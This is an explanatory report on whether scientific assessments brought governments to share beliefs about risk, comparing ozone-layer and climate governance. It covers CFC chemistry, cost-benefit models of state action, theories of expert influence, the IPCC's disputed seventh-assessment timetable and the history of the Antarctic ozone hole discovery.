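# Whether scientific assessment brought states to share beliefs about risk in ozone and climate governance

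## The two problems, the treaties, and what it means for states to share a belief about risk

Gases that people release into the air cause both ozone depletion and climate change. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), a family of industrial gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans, thin the layer of ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide, methane and some other gases trap heat and warm the planet. Governments commissioned scientific assessments of both problems. These are formal reviews in which many experts judge the state of knowledge. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme have sponsored the ozone assessments since the 1980s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988, produces the climate assessments.

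Sunstein reported in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, a 2007 law-review article, that world emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by more than 95%. Greenhouse gas emissions, by contrast, reached a record 56.8 billion tonnes in 2024, with each gas counted as the amount of carbon dioxide that has the same warming effect, according to *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Earth System Science Data, 2026). One explanation is that scientists persuaded governments about ozone but not about climate. Whether that is right depends on what governments came to believe, which is hard to establish, and on whether their beliefs decided what they did.

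### How CFCs destroy ozone

An ozone molecule is three oxygen atoms bound together. About 90% of the world's ozone lies in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere that begins 10 to 15 kilometres up. If all the ozone in the air were brought down to ground level, it would form a layer about three millimetres thick. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's UV-B, the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts, weakens the immune system and damages crops. These figures, and the chemistry that follows, come from *Twenty Questions and Answers About the Ozone Layer* (2022), a guide by the Scientific Assessment Panel, the expert body that serves the ozone treaty.

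CFCs react with almost nothing near the ground. This made them good refrigerants, and it is also the root of the trouble, because nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down and they survive long enough for the winds to carry them into the stratosphere. There the ultraviolet light is strong enough to split them, which sets chlorine free. Two reactions then repeat:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

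In the first, a chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule. In the second, the resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives its own oxygen up. One ozone molecule has gone, and the chlorine atom is free to start again. A single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere. (Over Antarctica in spring, reactions on clouds that form only in extreme cold speed the process up so much that they open the "ozone hole".)

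CFCs also stay in the atmosphere for decades. It takes about 52 years to remove 63% of a given quantity of CFC-11, and 102 years for CFC-12, so the harm continues long after the emissions stop. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *20 Questions and Answers*, the ozone treaty has allowed no CFC production since January 2010, apart from a few very small exemptions. Yet according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level only by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. The hole's size also varies from year to year, and the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to an unusually strong ring of polar winds and says the long-term recovery is still on track.

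### How greenhouse gases warm the planet

Sunlight warms the Earth's surface, which gives off the energy as infrared radiation. Greenhouse gases absorb some of this radiation and re-emit it in all directions, including back down. The Royal Society's *The Basics of Climate Change* explains that without these gases the surface would be tens of degrees colder. When more are added, less energy leaves the planet than arrives, and the planet warms until the two balance again.

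For some 10,000 years before the nineteenth century, carbon dioxide made up between 260 and 280 of every million molecules of air. That number was 316 in 1959 and 425.6 in 2025. Chemists can trace the extra carbon to fossil fuels because it is low in radioactive carbon-14, which fossil fuels are old enough to have lost.

Scientists are less certain how much warming follows. Each doubling of the carbon dioxide concentration would by itself raise the average temperature by about 1°C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which is also a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea that absorb more sunlight. Clouds are the least certain part of the calculation. They could increase or reduce the warming, though the Royal Society reports that on balance they probably increase it. In its fifth assessment, the IPCC put the likely eventual warming from a doubling at between 1.5°C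 and 4.5°C. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that the problem can look minimal or catastrophic depending on the value one picks. There is much less doubt about the warming so far. By 2025, human activity had warmed the planet by 1.37°C.

### Protection as a public good

Most CFC emissions came from the Northern Hemisphere, but the Scientific Assessment Panel finds comparable amounts of these gases in the stratosphere of both hemispheres, because winds mix long-lived gases through the lower atmosphere within weeks to months. Cutting an English factory's CFC emissions by a tonne therefore reduces chlorine over Australia about as much as over England. Carbon dioxide spreads around the world in the same way.

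Economists call an intact ozone layer and a stable climate public goods, because nobody can shut others out of them and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for anyone else. Public goods invite free-riding, which means enjoying the protection others provide while contributing little. A state's "contribution" here is whatever it does or pays to reduce the shared risk. A state that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost of the cut but shares the benefit with everyone, including states that did nothing.

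Governments have tried to deal with this mainly through five treaties:

- **1985, Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer.** States agreed to cooperate on research, observation and the exchange of information.
- **1987, Montreal Protocol.** It set binding controls on the production and consumption of CFCs and other ozone-depleting substances. Every state in the world has since ratified it.
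- **1992, UN Framework Convention on Climate Change.** Its stated aim is to hold greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous" human interference with the climate.
- **1997, Kyoto Protocol.** It set a binding goal of cutting emissions to an average of 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. Some members, China among them, had no obligation to cut.
- **2015, Paris Agreement.** Each country sets its own pledge, known as a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and the members review the pledges over time.

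### What "sharing the science" can mean

Sunstein traces the science of global warming to a paper of 1896 and the theory of ozone depletion to one of 1974. States agreed on a binding ozone treaty within thirteen years of the 1974 paper, but took a century to agree on one for climate. Grundmann uses this contrast to argue against what he calls the linear model, the assumption that scientific findings lead naturally to policy once experts agree. The contrast makes it hard to believe that knowledge was enough to produce a treaty, though the two cases differ in too many other ways to show that the assessments had no influence.

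Some of the confusion comes from the phrase "sharing the science", which can refer to agreement on separate matters. One is physical cause and effect, such as whether chlorine from CFCs destroys ozone or how much a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the planet. Scientific assessments deal mostly with this.

Governments can agree on the physics of climate change and still disagree about how much the damage matters. Damage valuation, which converts degrees of warming into a sum of money or welfare, has produced very different figures among people who accept the same physics. Effects also depend on a country's situation, since the same warming may ruin harvests in one place and lengthen the growing season in another.

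Another kind of agreement concerns what one's own state should do. A government may accept the physics and consider the damage serious, yet still conclude that others should pay first or that a particular treaty is a bad bargain. Sunstein describes roughly this view of Kyoto in the United States, where officials at many points on the political spectrum thought the protocol was a bad deal for the country, whatever they believed about the atmosphere.

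In this report, a government's risk belief is its view of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. This includes the physics and the damage but not the decision about what to do, because the question is whether the belief affects that decision. Convergence means that states' risk beliefs become more alike over time.

### When a state acts alone

A simple rule connects belief to action. A state that looks only to its own interest will act alone when

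p × D > c

where p is the probability it gives to the harm being real, D is the damage to itself that its action would avert if the harm is real, and c is what the action costs it.

Suppose two states would each face a cost of 20 for acting, which would avert damage of 100 for the first and 10 for the second. After reading a scientific assessment, both raise their estimate of p from 0.1 to 0.9. The first state's expected benefit from acting rises from 10, which is less than the cost, to 90, which is more, so it now has good reason to act. The second state's expected benefit rises only from 1 to 9, still well below the cost, so it continues not to act. Both states drew the same conclusion from the same report, but only the first contributes.

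Rearranging the rule gives the threshold of belief at which a state switches, c/D. For the first state this is 0.2. For the second it is 2, and since no probability can exceed 1, no evidence about p could change its choice. New science changes a state's choice only if it moves p across that state's threshold. A government that already put the risk at 0.3 and had D = 100 was acting before the assessment came out, so becoming more certain of the risk would not change its choice.

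Free-riding arises because D counts only the damage that a state's own action averts from itself. Suppose that a hundred identical states each emit 1% of a gas, that harm is proportional to emissions, and that each state would suffer damage of 1,000 if none of them cut. A state that stops emitting spares itself 1% of that damage, so its D is 10. If stopping costs 20, it will not act alone, however certain it is of the danger. Yet its cut would also spare each of the other ninety-nine states 10, so the world would avoid damage of 1,000 at a cost of 20. If all hundred states stopped emitting, each would pay 20 and avoid the full 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if all had cooperated. Shared belief about the danger does not remove the dilemma, but a treaty might, by making each state's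 cut depend on the cuts of the others.

Sunstein argues that for the United States the ozone problem was never a dilemma of this sort. The country stood to lose so much from ozone depletion that taking the steps in the Montreal Protocol would have been worthwhile even if no other country had joined. In prominent analyses of the Kyoto Protocol, the costs to the United States far exceeded the benefits, and in some of the most influential, the country would have been a net loser even if every party complied. Sunstein does not vouch for the figures, but describes how the costs and benefits looked to officials at the time, since the rule calls for perceived values. His account remains an inference, because a decision that matches the published cost-benefit analysis may have had other causes. He allows that interest groups or moral commitments can override such calculations.

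The rule also treats a government as a single decision-maker, and it treats harm as something that either happens or doesn't, although climate change has a range of possible outcomes, each with its own probability. It is still useful because it separates belief, damage and cost, which arguments about the influence of science often fail to do.

### Belief and stated position

Nobody can observe p directly. What outsiders see is what governments say and do, and governments have reasons to say things they don't believe.

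Negotiators can cite scientific uncertainty to avoid admitting that they don't want to pay for controls. Grundmann describes a suggestive case among CFC manufacturers. After the United States enacted a partial ban on CFCs in spray cans in 1977, American producers complained that their European rivals had an unfair advantage, and from 1986 they began to reconsider their opposition to controls. European producers kept resisting regulation and citing scientific uncertainty. Both groups could read the same research, so the professed doubt seems to have followed commercial interest. The Europeans may still have been sincere, since people with a lot to lose from a finding may honestly demand stronger evidence for it, but this is very hard to judge from outside.

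Accepting a treaty can also be weak evidence of what a state believes about a risk when the state gives up nothing by joining. China could ratify Kyoto without promising any emissions cuts, so its ratification revealed little about how dangerous it thought warming was. Sunstein adds that a leader may back environmental measures to signal concern to voters or other countries.

Actions are better evidence of a state's beliefs than words, but they can also mislead. In the earlier example, a state with D = 100 and p = 0.1 declines to pay 20 for an expected benefit of 10. If a chemical company then invents a substitute that lowers the cost to 8, the state will act even though its belief has not changed. An observer who knows only that an assessment came out the same year will credit the scientists. This is a real concern for ozone, because low-cost substitutes were becoming available as the evidence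 grew.

Private records are the most direct evidence that states have actually come to share a belief about risk. In cabinet minutes, internal risk estimates, instructions to negotiators and similar documents, officials put down what they thought the danger was without a foreign audience in mind. These records need careful reading, since officials also write memos to win arguments with other ministries. A change of position soon after a new finding is also evidence if the costs of acting stay fixed, because then cost cannot explain the change. Spending on protection at home is evidence too, since a government that quietly builds higher sea walls while questioning global warming in public probably believes more than it admits.

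Governments can learn from the science without converging, so even good evidence of learning does not show convergence. If one state raises its estimate of a risk from 0.1 to 0.5 and another raises its estimate from 0.5 to 0.9, both have learned from the science, but they are as far apart as before. Showing convergence requires evidence of this quality for several states on at least two dates.

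## How research becomes a statement that governments accept

Ozone and climate assessments both start from thousands of published papers and end with a short summary for officials. Governments have more say over the climate summary because they negotiate its wording with the authors before publication.

### The ozone assessments

The most ambitious ozone assessment before the Montreal Protocol began in 1984. The US agencies NASA and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration launched it with WMO, the UN Environment Programme, the US Federal Aviation Administration, the West German research ministry and the European Commission. Richard Benedick, who had been the chief US negotiator for the protocol, told a Senate committee in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that about 150 scientists of various nationalities worked on the assessment for more than a year under American leadership.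 The scientists produced *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, three volumes totalling nearly 1,100 pages.

The European Commission co-sponsored the study, yet Benedick names the European Community as the main opponent of CFC controls in the negotiations that followed. He considers a common body of data a precondition for the eventual deal. That may be right, but for a while the two sides had the same data and still disagreed about what to do.

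The Montreal Protocol made such reviews permanent. Its members must reassess the controls at least every four years, and they convene expert panels to advise them. There are now three:

- **The Scientific Assessment Panel** reviews the state of the ozone layer and the gases that affect it.
- **The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel** reviews what more ultraviolet light does to health, crops and ecosystems.
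- **The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel** reviews which substitutes exist for each use of the chemicals and what they cost. Its members include engineers from industry.

The three panels correspond loosely to the three terms in the rule for when a state acts alone, p × D > c. The first panel's work bears mostly on p, the second's on D and the third's on c. Governments choose the questions and receive the reports, but they do not negotiate the findings. Scientists write the text, other scientists review it, and the treaty's members then decide whether to tighten the controls. Benedick writes that the negotiators designed the protocol this way so that they could adjust the measures as the uncertainties narrowed. He is not a neutral judge, because he negotiated the treaty himself, but the list of controlled chemicals did grow from 8 to more than 90.

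### How the IPCC came about

Climate also had expert reviews in the 1980s, from the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, which worked under WMO and the UN Environment Programme. Benedick describes the group as small and largely self-selected. In the summer of 1987, while preparing for the final ozone negotiation, he recommended that the United States propose a formal international body for climate, similar to what it was doing on ozone. He thought findings would be more credible if they came from a larger and more varied group of scientists under intergovernmental auspices.

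Some officials in the Reagan administration who usually opposed environmental measures liked the idea for another reason. According to Benedick, they expected it to give governments "more control over the science". Environmental groups were wary of it. Benedick was recalling his own proposal eighteen years later, so his account is not enough to establish why the United States backed the panel. But it suggests that support for an assessment need not reflect concern about the risk, since an official who feared climate change and one who wanted to keep the scientists in check could both vote for the same institution.

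WMO and the UN Environment Programme founded the IPCC in 1988. That December the UN General Assembly gave it the task of assessing the size, timing and possible effects of climate change, along with "realistic response strategies", as Keating recounts in *Q&A* (2026).

### From outline to approved summary

The IPCC has 195 member countries and does no research of its own. Hundreds of scientists volunteer their time to assess what others have published. Working Group I covers the physical science, Working Group II the impacts of climate change and how to adapt to them, and Working Group III the ways of reducing emissions. Each group writes a report, and a synthesis report then draws the three together. The panel has completed six rounds of this since 1990. The main steps, most of which appear in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026), are as follows:

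1. Governments agree on an outline for each report.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts, and the panel's elected scientific leaders choose the authors from among them.
3. The authors write a first draft, and other experts review it.
4. Experts and governments review a second draft.
5. Governments review the final draft.
6. Government delegates meet the authors and approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

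At the last step, a delegate can ask for a sentence to be changed, but the new wording must stay consistent with the underlying chapters, and the authors are there to object if it isn't. Decisions need consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence for hours. Governments "accept" the long chapters as a comprehensive and balanced account without going through each line.

Approval commits a government to very little. It has agreed that the summary fairly states the research, but it has not agreed to cut emissions, pay for anything or adopt any policy, and the panel's own rulebook requires reports to be "neutral with respect to policy". The Friends World Committee for Consultation, a Quaker body that observes IPCC meetings, is more hopeful. In a note on one of these meetings, FWCC (2025) described government adoption of the summary as establishing "a line of accountability".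 This is partly right. A government that has approved a sentence will find it awkward to deny it in treaty talks a year later, and campaigners at home can quote it, but the only penalty is embarrassment.

Approval is also poor evidence of what a government believes about risk. A delegation may approve a sentence because it agrees, because it doesn't want to be the last one objecting, or because the sentence doesn't affect its interests. The need for consensus also favours statements that the most reluctant government can accept. Grundmann argues that the climate consensus covers minimal claims, such as that people have most likely caused the observed warming, but not how much warming a doubling of carbon dioxide will bring, which governments would need to know to weigh costs against benefits.

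### Haas's theory of expert influence

The political scientist Peter Haas offered the best-known account of how experts might change what governments want. *Introduction* (Haas, 1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise who share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. To qualify, atmospheric chemists who agreed about chlorine's effect on ozone would also have to want something done about it, for shared reasons.

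The theory is a causal claim with several stages. Officials face a problem whose workings they don't understand, so they cannot tell what their country's interest is. They ask specialists to interpret the problem for them. Some of the specialists then gain posts or standing advisory roles in ministries and international secretariats, and their view becomes part of how those bodies routinely work. From these positions, they can tell officials what the national interest is, or point to the aspects of the problem from which officials will work it out for themselves. Officials persuaded in one country can then influence other governments. Once experts have helped set up an institution, cooperation may outlast the balance of power that first made it possible.

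Haas argues that experts can influence governments only when technical uncertainty leads governments to seek advice, and when the experts agree among themselves and keep their access to policymakers. He also concedes that the distribution of power between states strongly limits how far policy follows the experts' preferences. John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning, one of those Haas introduces, suggests that expert agreement could shape policy only in areas away from the main political fights.

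Haas argued in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) that a community of atmospheric scientists and concerned policymakers affected the timing and strictness of ozone controls. Its members persuaded individuals and, in some cases, took over decision-making channels. Haas gave most weight to their influence on the United States and on DuPont, the largest CFC producer, because this changed the circumstances in which other governments and firms had to decide.

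If experts convince Washington, and Washington then presses a second government to accept controls while the biggest producer prepares to sell substitutes, that government may sign without raising its estimate of the danger. Haas's account of ozone therefore allows policies to converge through power and markets, even if only one or two governments change their beliefs about the risk.

He proposes a good test, which is to compare policymakers' beliefs and actions in one country over time, and then compare countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. But experts may be most active where governments already want to hear from them, in which case the comparison between countries will overstate their influence. The ozone study draws on more than 35 interviews from 1988 to 1990 and on files from the UN Environment Programme and the US State Department. The files are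 the stronger evidence, since interviewees who had just taken part in a celebrated treaty may well have exaggerated how much their arguments mattered.

### Objections to the linear model

Grundmann groups Haas with Benedick and with Mostafa Tolba, who headed the UN Environment Programme during the negotiations, as writers who credit the Montreal agreement to science that "spoke with one voice" and pushed the sceptics aside. He objects that the most important report on long-term ozone loss, by the Ozone Trends Panel, appeared only in 1988, after governments had signed. This is a good argument against the idea that governments waited for proof. It is weaker against Haas, because his theory concerns what officials do when they are uncertain, and because *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* came before the treaty. Haas's theory is also not really linear, since it holds that knowledge affects policy only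 when someone with access brings it into a ministry.

Karen Litfin raised a deeper objection in *Ozone Discourses* (1994). She argued that political aims influence how go-betweens, whom she called knowledge brokers, present findings to officials. These brokers, many of them in government agencies, choose which results to stress and how to frame them. The same research could therefore support a call for immediate cuts or for more study. Her account fits the two sides' behaviour before Montreal better than the idea that experts spoke with one voice. It also makes the influence of science harder to measure, since a frame may have succeeded because of the interests behind it.

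Grundmann's own explanation rests on the distinction between tame and wicked problems, which Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber drew in 1973. A tame problem has an identifiable solution, and people can tell when they have reached it. With a wicked problem, such as crime, people dispute what would count as success and keep revising the definition. Grundmann considers ozone a tame problem because governments could regulate the chemicals or wait, success meant returning chlorine to its earlier level, and engineers could find replacements. He considers climate change a wicked problem. He lists twelve possible responses, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to vegetarian diets and the abolition of capitalism, many of which conflict, and sees no prospect of scientific advisers settling the choice between them.

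This explains why the ozone panels' advice could go almost directly into a schedule of cuts while IPCC reports could not, a difference that Haas's theory leaves unclear. But the ozone problem looks tamer in hindsight than it did when the negotiations opened. Benedick recalls that European, Japanese and Soviet officials maintained at the time that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, cost too much or would not work. The treaty and its panels then made the problem tamer, because regulation gave companies a reason to look for substitutes and the technology panel told governments which ones worked.

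Researchers on the Global Environmental Assessment project, based at Harvard, concluded that an assessment influences people who regard it as credible, salient and legitimate. They find it credible if they trust the science, salient if it answers a question they face in time for the decision, and legitimate if they think the process was fair and took account of people like them. These judgements can differ from country to country, and strengthening an assessment in one respect can weaken it in another. For example, involving more governments may make a report more legitimate but delay it until after the decision.

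These criteria explain why a government ignores an assessment better than they predict what it will do after accepting one, since they leave out what the cuts would cost. Haas's theory is most useful early in a problem, when officials don't yet know what they want. Once they know, as most governments now do on climate, the costs and available options that Grundmann stresses probably explain more.

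### The dispute over the seventh assessment

The IPCC began its seventh assessment in July 2023. In January 2024 governments agreed to publish the synthesis report in 2029, but they could not agree on dates for the three working group reports. They failed again at the next five meetings, in Sofia, Hangzhou, Lima, Bangkok and, in October 2026, Addis Ababa. The obstacle is the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a review of collective progress that is due to conclude in late 2028 and inform the next round of national pledges.

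Delegates in Addis Ababa ended up with four timetables. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, sets them out for Third World Network, a campaigning organisation whose coverage leans towards the slower schedule:

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Reducing emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
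| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Many developed countries, the small island states and the least developed countries want all three reports in 2028 (Basu, 2026, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*), mainly so that the stocktake can use the latest science. At the Bangkok meeting in March, the Netherlands said that delivering the reports after the stocktake would "significantly lower" their relevance to policy. The Cook Islands, supported by Australia, Chile, Norway and others, said the faster plan left enough time for review. Both statements appear in *IPCC* (2026), an account of the meeting by the specialist climate publication Carbon Brief.

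India, Saudi Arabia, Russia, China and Kenya favour a longer schedule. India says it wants scientists from developing countries to be able to take part properly, and that the IPCC does more than serve one treaty process. Saudi Arabia objects to overlapping reviews and the load on small government teams, and says the plan should not follow "the political priorities of a select group". Russia wants more time for authors and reviewers, and Kenya stresses the inclusion of developing countries.

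These complaints have some substance. CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* notes that the previous assessment took nearly eight years. The faster plan for this one gives authors chosen in August 2025 less than three years to finish. The panel has also known about the mismatch between its cycle and the five-yearly stocktake since at least 2017, when it set up a task group that ended in deadlock. But many of the countries with the fewest officials to spare support the faster plan, although Yemen, one of the least developed countries, backed Saudi Arabia's proposal in Bangkok.

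The two sides disagree over how the science is used, and neither cites doubt about whether people are warming the planet. All four options in the table have the physical science report out by May 2028, in time for the stocktake. The dispute is over the reports on impacts and on reducing emissions, which bear more directly on what countries should do. At the Bangkok meeting, Saudi Arabia, China and Russia played down the reports' role in the stocktake, and Saudi Arabia, India and Russia asked for rules to keep "external factors" from affecting the timing.

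Motives are harder to establish. Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and gas, so they would not welcome a report on cutting emissions just before countries write new pledges. That would not explain Kenya's position, and a government can have both selfish and sincere reasons. Still, so many governments probably would not fight over a publication date for nearly three years if they all thought the reports made no difference. They seem to expect the reports to give someone an advantage in the negotiations, which could happen even if nobody changes their mind about the risk.

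Countries are now also arguing about the IPCC's budget. The panel depends largely on voluntary contributions, its spending has exceeded its income for several years, and the United States has left. Some countries also objected to budget proposals because they seemed to favour one timetable, so the Addis Ababa meeting ended without a budget for 2027. A Chilean delegate explained in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) that without a budget the secretariat may not spend even the money it has. More than 30 African countries warned that they would struggle to join an online session scheduled for December, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to take part.

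That session agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which the panel's chair, Jim Skea, called a "severe compromise". The IPCC announced in a press release that work on all the planned reports could continue. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs Working Group I, called the release "misleading" because the work would go on "under very difficult conditions", according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Governments put off deciding the timetable until they meet in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said in April that all three reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the dates before the end of 2026, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the Addis Ababa meeting. If he was right, at least one report will now miss the stocktake, and the countries that wanted a slower schedule will have got much of what they wanted just by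 withholding consent.

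## What the ozone evidence changed, and when, from 1974 to 1990

British scientists announced the ozone hole in 1985. Two years later, before scientists had established what caused it, states agreed to a treaty that only required them to halve their CFCs. They agreed to a full phase-out in 1990. People often remember this sequence as a hole followed by a ban. Besl's *By Fighting the Ozone Hole, We Accidentally Saved Ourselves*, for example, describes the 1987 treaty as a United Nations agreement to ban the chemicals responsible.

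| Date | Findings and forecasts | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone | |
| 1976 | US academy forecasts an eventual loss of 7.5% | |
| 1978 | | United States bans most CFC sprays |
| About 1980 | US academy raises its forecast to 16.5% | |
| 1982–84 | Forecasts fall | |
| March 1985 | | Vienna Convention, without controls |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole | |
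| Autumn 1986 | First expedition suspects a chemical cause | |
| December 1986 | | Treaty talks resume |
| September 1987 | | Montreal Protocol |
| October 1987 | Second expedition links the hole to chlorine | |
| March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel reports | US Senate approves the protocol |
| Early 1989 | Expedition finds similar chemistry over the Arctic | European Community and United States back a phase-out |
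| June 1990 | | London amendments |

### The spray-can bans

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, published their theory that CFCs destroy ozone before anyone had measured any ozone loss. At a press conference they warned that a 10% loss could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States, and they called for a ban on CFCs in cosmetic sprays. CFC manufacturers took out full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and a trade magazine suggested that the two men were Soviet agents (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

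In 1978, US agencies banned all non-essential CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products, though Grundmann dates the ban to 1977. Canada, the Netherlands and Sweden also passed bans, while most of Europe kept using CFC sprays.

The United States had acted on a theory alone, but acting cost very little. Nearly every American company had already switched by the time of the ban, according to Andersen and colleagues, and the alternatives were so much cheaper that Mexican manufacturers switched too. In the rule p × D > c, a cost near zero makes action worthwhile at almost any p, so the ban shows only that officials gave the theory some credence.

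The United States left some uses of CFCs alone, including refrigeration, although a tonne of CFCs from refrigerators does as much harm as a tonne from hairspray. According to NASA's (2023) history of its ozone research, Congress confined the policy to particular products because industry said that substitutes would be harder to find for the others. The difficulty of finding substitutes, rather than officials' belief about the danger, can explain why they treated the two uses differently.

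### Forecasts that kept moving

The forecasts of ozone loss available to governments changed every few years. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a US National Academy of Sciences panel had raised its forecast of the eventual loss from 7.5% to 16.5%. A British government report from about the same time described such estimates as being of doubtful significance. The headlines of two Science News articles suggest that the estimates then fell: *Ozone Depletion* (1982), which announced that they had halved, and *Lower Estimates for Ozone Decrease* (1984). By January 1986 the models projected a global loss of 5% to 8% by the end of the twenty-first century.

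The forecasts were unstable partly because other gases also affect ozone. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* explained that the predicted effect of CFCs depended strongly on how fast methane, nitrous oxide and carbon dioxide rose over the same period. Methane and nitrous oxide take part in reactions that affect ozone, while carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. A modeller who changed an assumption about one of these gases would therefore get a different forecast for CFCs, even without new evidence about CFCs.

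US policy stalled in the early 1980s. The Reagan administration suspended proposed controls in 1981. That year Donald Heath, a NASA satellite researcher, told the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) that his data showed a 1% loss of ozone worldwide. The agency called this "mildly suggestive", and he did not pursue the matter. Even Robert Watson, the chemist who ran NASA's upper-atmosphere research and thought the threat was real, sided with industry in 1984 and asked for more research before any further bans.

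Watson did change how governments received the science. In the early 1980s there were six assessments, by or for the European Community, NASA, the US academy, the British government and two UN bodies. *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists* (Grundmann 2002) reports Watson as saying that industry and others focused on the differences between them rather than their common ground. He merged them into the single assessment that became *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*. According to Litfin, whom NASA quotes, organisers invited some scientists who had little to contribute, hoping they would raise interest in their home countries. A single report made it harder for a government to pick the national assessment that suited it, but it did not make the forecasts more certain.

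The Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no controls and mentioned CFCs only in an annex, among many substances "thought to have the potential" to alter the ozone layer. This is consistent with the weak evidence at the time, but European opposition to controls would have produced much the same text.

### The Antarctic hole

Two months later, the British Antarctic Survey reported an ozone loss that nobody had predicted. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) showed that spring ozone above the Halley Bay station had fallen sharply. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would make a layer one millimetre thick at ground level. Halley Bay's October reading fell from about 300 units in 1975 to under 200 in 1984, according to *Reductions of Antarctic ozone due to synergistic interactions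 of chlorine and bromine* (McElroy, Salawitch and colleagues, 1986).

Benedick puts the Antarctic ozone loss at about 40% compared with the 1960s. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, gives about 30% for the early 1980s as a whole. The two figures are compatible because the loss was still growing, so an average over several years is smaller than the latest reading.

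Until then, scientists had expected CFCs to reduce total ozone by about 1% a decade, with the first losses at around 40 kilometres up, where there is little ozone. The models left out the reactions on polar clouds and did not indicate a threshold. According to Benedick, chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 without any visible effect on ozone before the collapse began.

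Farman and his colleagues suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic stratosphere unusually sensitive to chlorine. Other scientists proposed explanations that did not involve CFCs. One was that ozone-poor air was rising from below and pushing the ozone-rich air aside. Another was that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, which then sank and destroyed ozone. If either explanation was right, cutting CFCs would not close the hole.

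### The satellite readings

*The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), by the NASA scientists Bhartia and McPeters, describes how the agency handled its satellite data. Judging by their account, the common story that satellites had detected the hole for years while their software discarded the evidence is mostly wrong. Benedick repeated that story to the Senate committee in 2005.

The software calculated ozone totals using 21 standard atmospheric profiles, which covered totals from 200 to 650 Dobson units. It could not reliably process readings far below that range, so it flagged them as suspect but kept them. Processing ran about nine months late, and the team reached the October 1983 data only in mid-1984. They soon noticed the many flagged readings over Antarctica and compared them with measurements from the South Pole ground station, which showed a normal value of about 300 Dobson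 units. The station's figure was wrong because someone had read the wrong channels on the instrument. New station data from October 1984 agreed with the satellite data, and in December the team submitted a summary for a conference in Prague the following August. The British paper appeared in May 1985, before the conference.

Bhartia and McPeters have reputations to defend, and Farman later recalled that nobody at NASA had been looking at the flagged data. But in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017), Gavin Schmidt published the summary itself, which predates Farman's paper by five months.

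The main failure was poor communication. The British team wrote to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm their low ozone readings, but the letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite instruments. A Japanese scientist, Shigeru Chubachi, presented similar readings at a conference in 1984, but few people noticed. By the end of that year, three groups on three continents had evidence of the hole, but it had not yet reached the treaty negotiators.

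### Whether the alarm produced the treaty

News of the ozone hole spread more through NASA's satellite maps than through the paper. Rowland borrowed one of the maps and gave it to the *New York Times*, which printed it in November 1985. Television news then repeatedly showed such maps, in which the hole was the size of the continental United States.

Benedick maintains that this did not settle anything in the negotiations. Most scientists, he says, treated the hole as an anomaly that might have natural causes, and thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people live. NASA's historian writes instead that the hole was "very much on the minds of negotiators", who took it as a warning. Bhartia and McPeters think the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing but did much to make the public and policymakers accept the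 phase-out.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the ozone hole could worry an official who thought it was probably natural. Suppose the models predict damage of 100, and an official sees a one-in-five chance that the hole is the first sign of damage of 600. The expected damage is then 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 600 = 200, twice what it was before, although the official still thinks the models are probably right. That official could honestly say the hole proved nothing and still want a treaty more than before.

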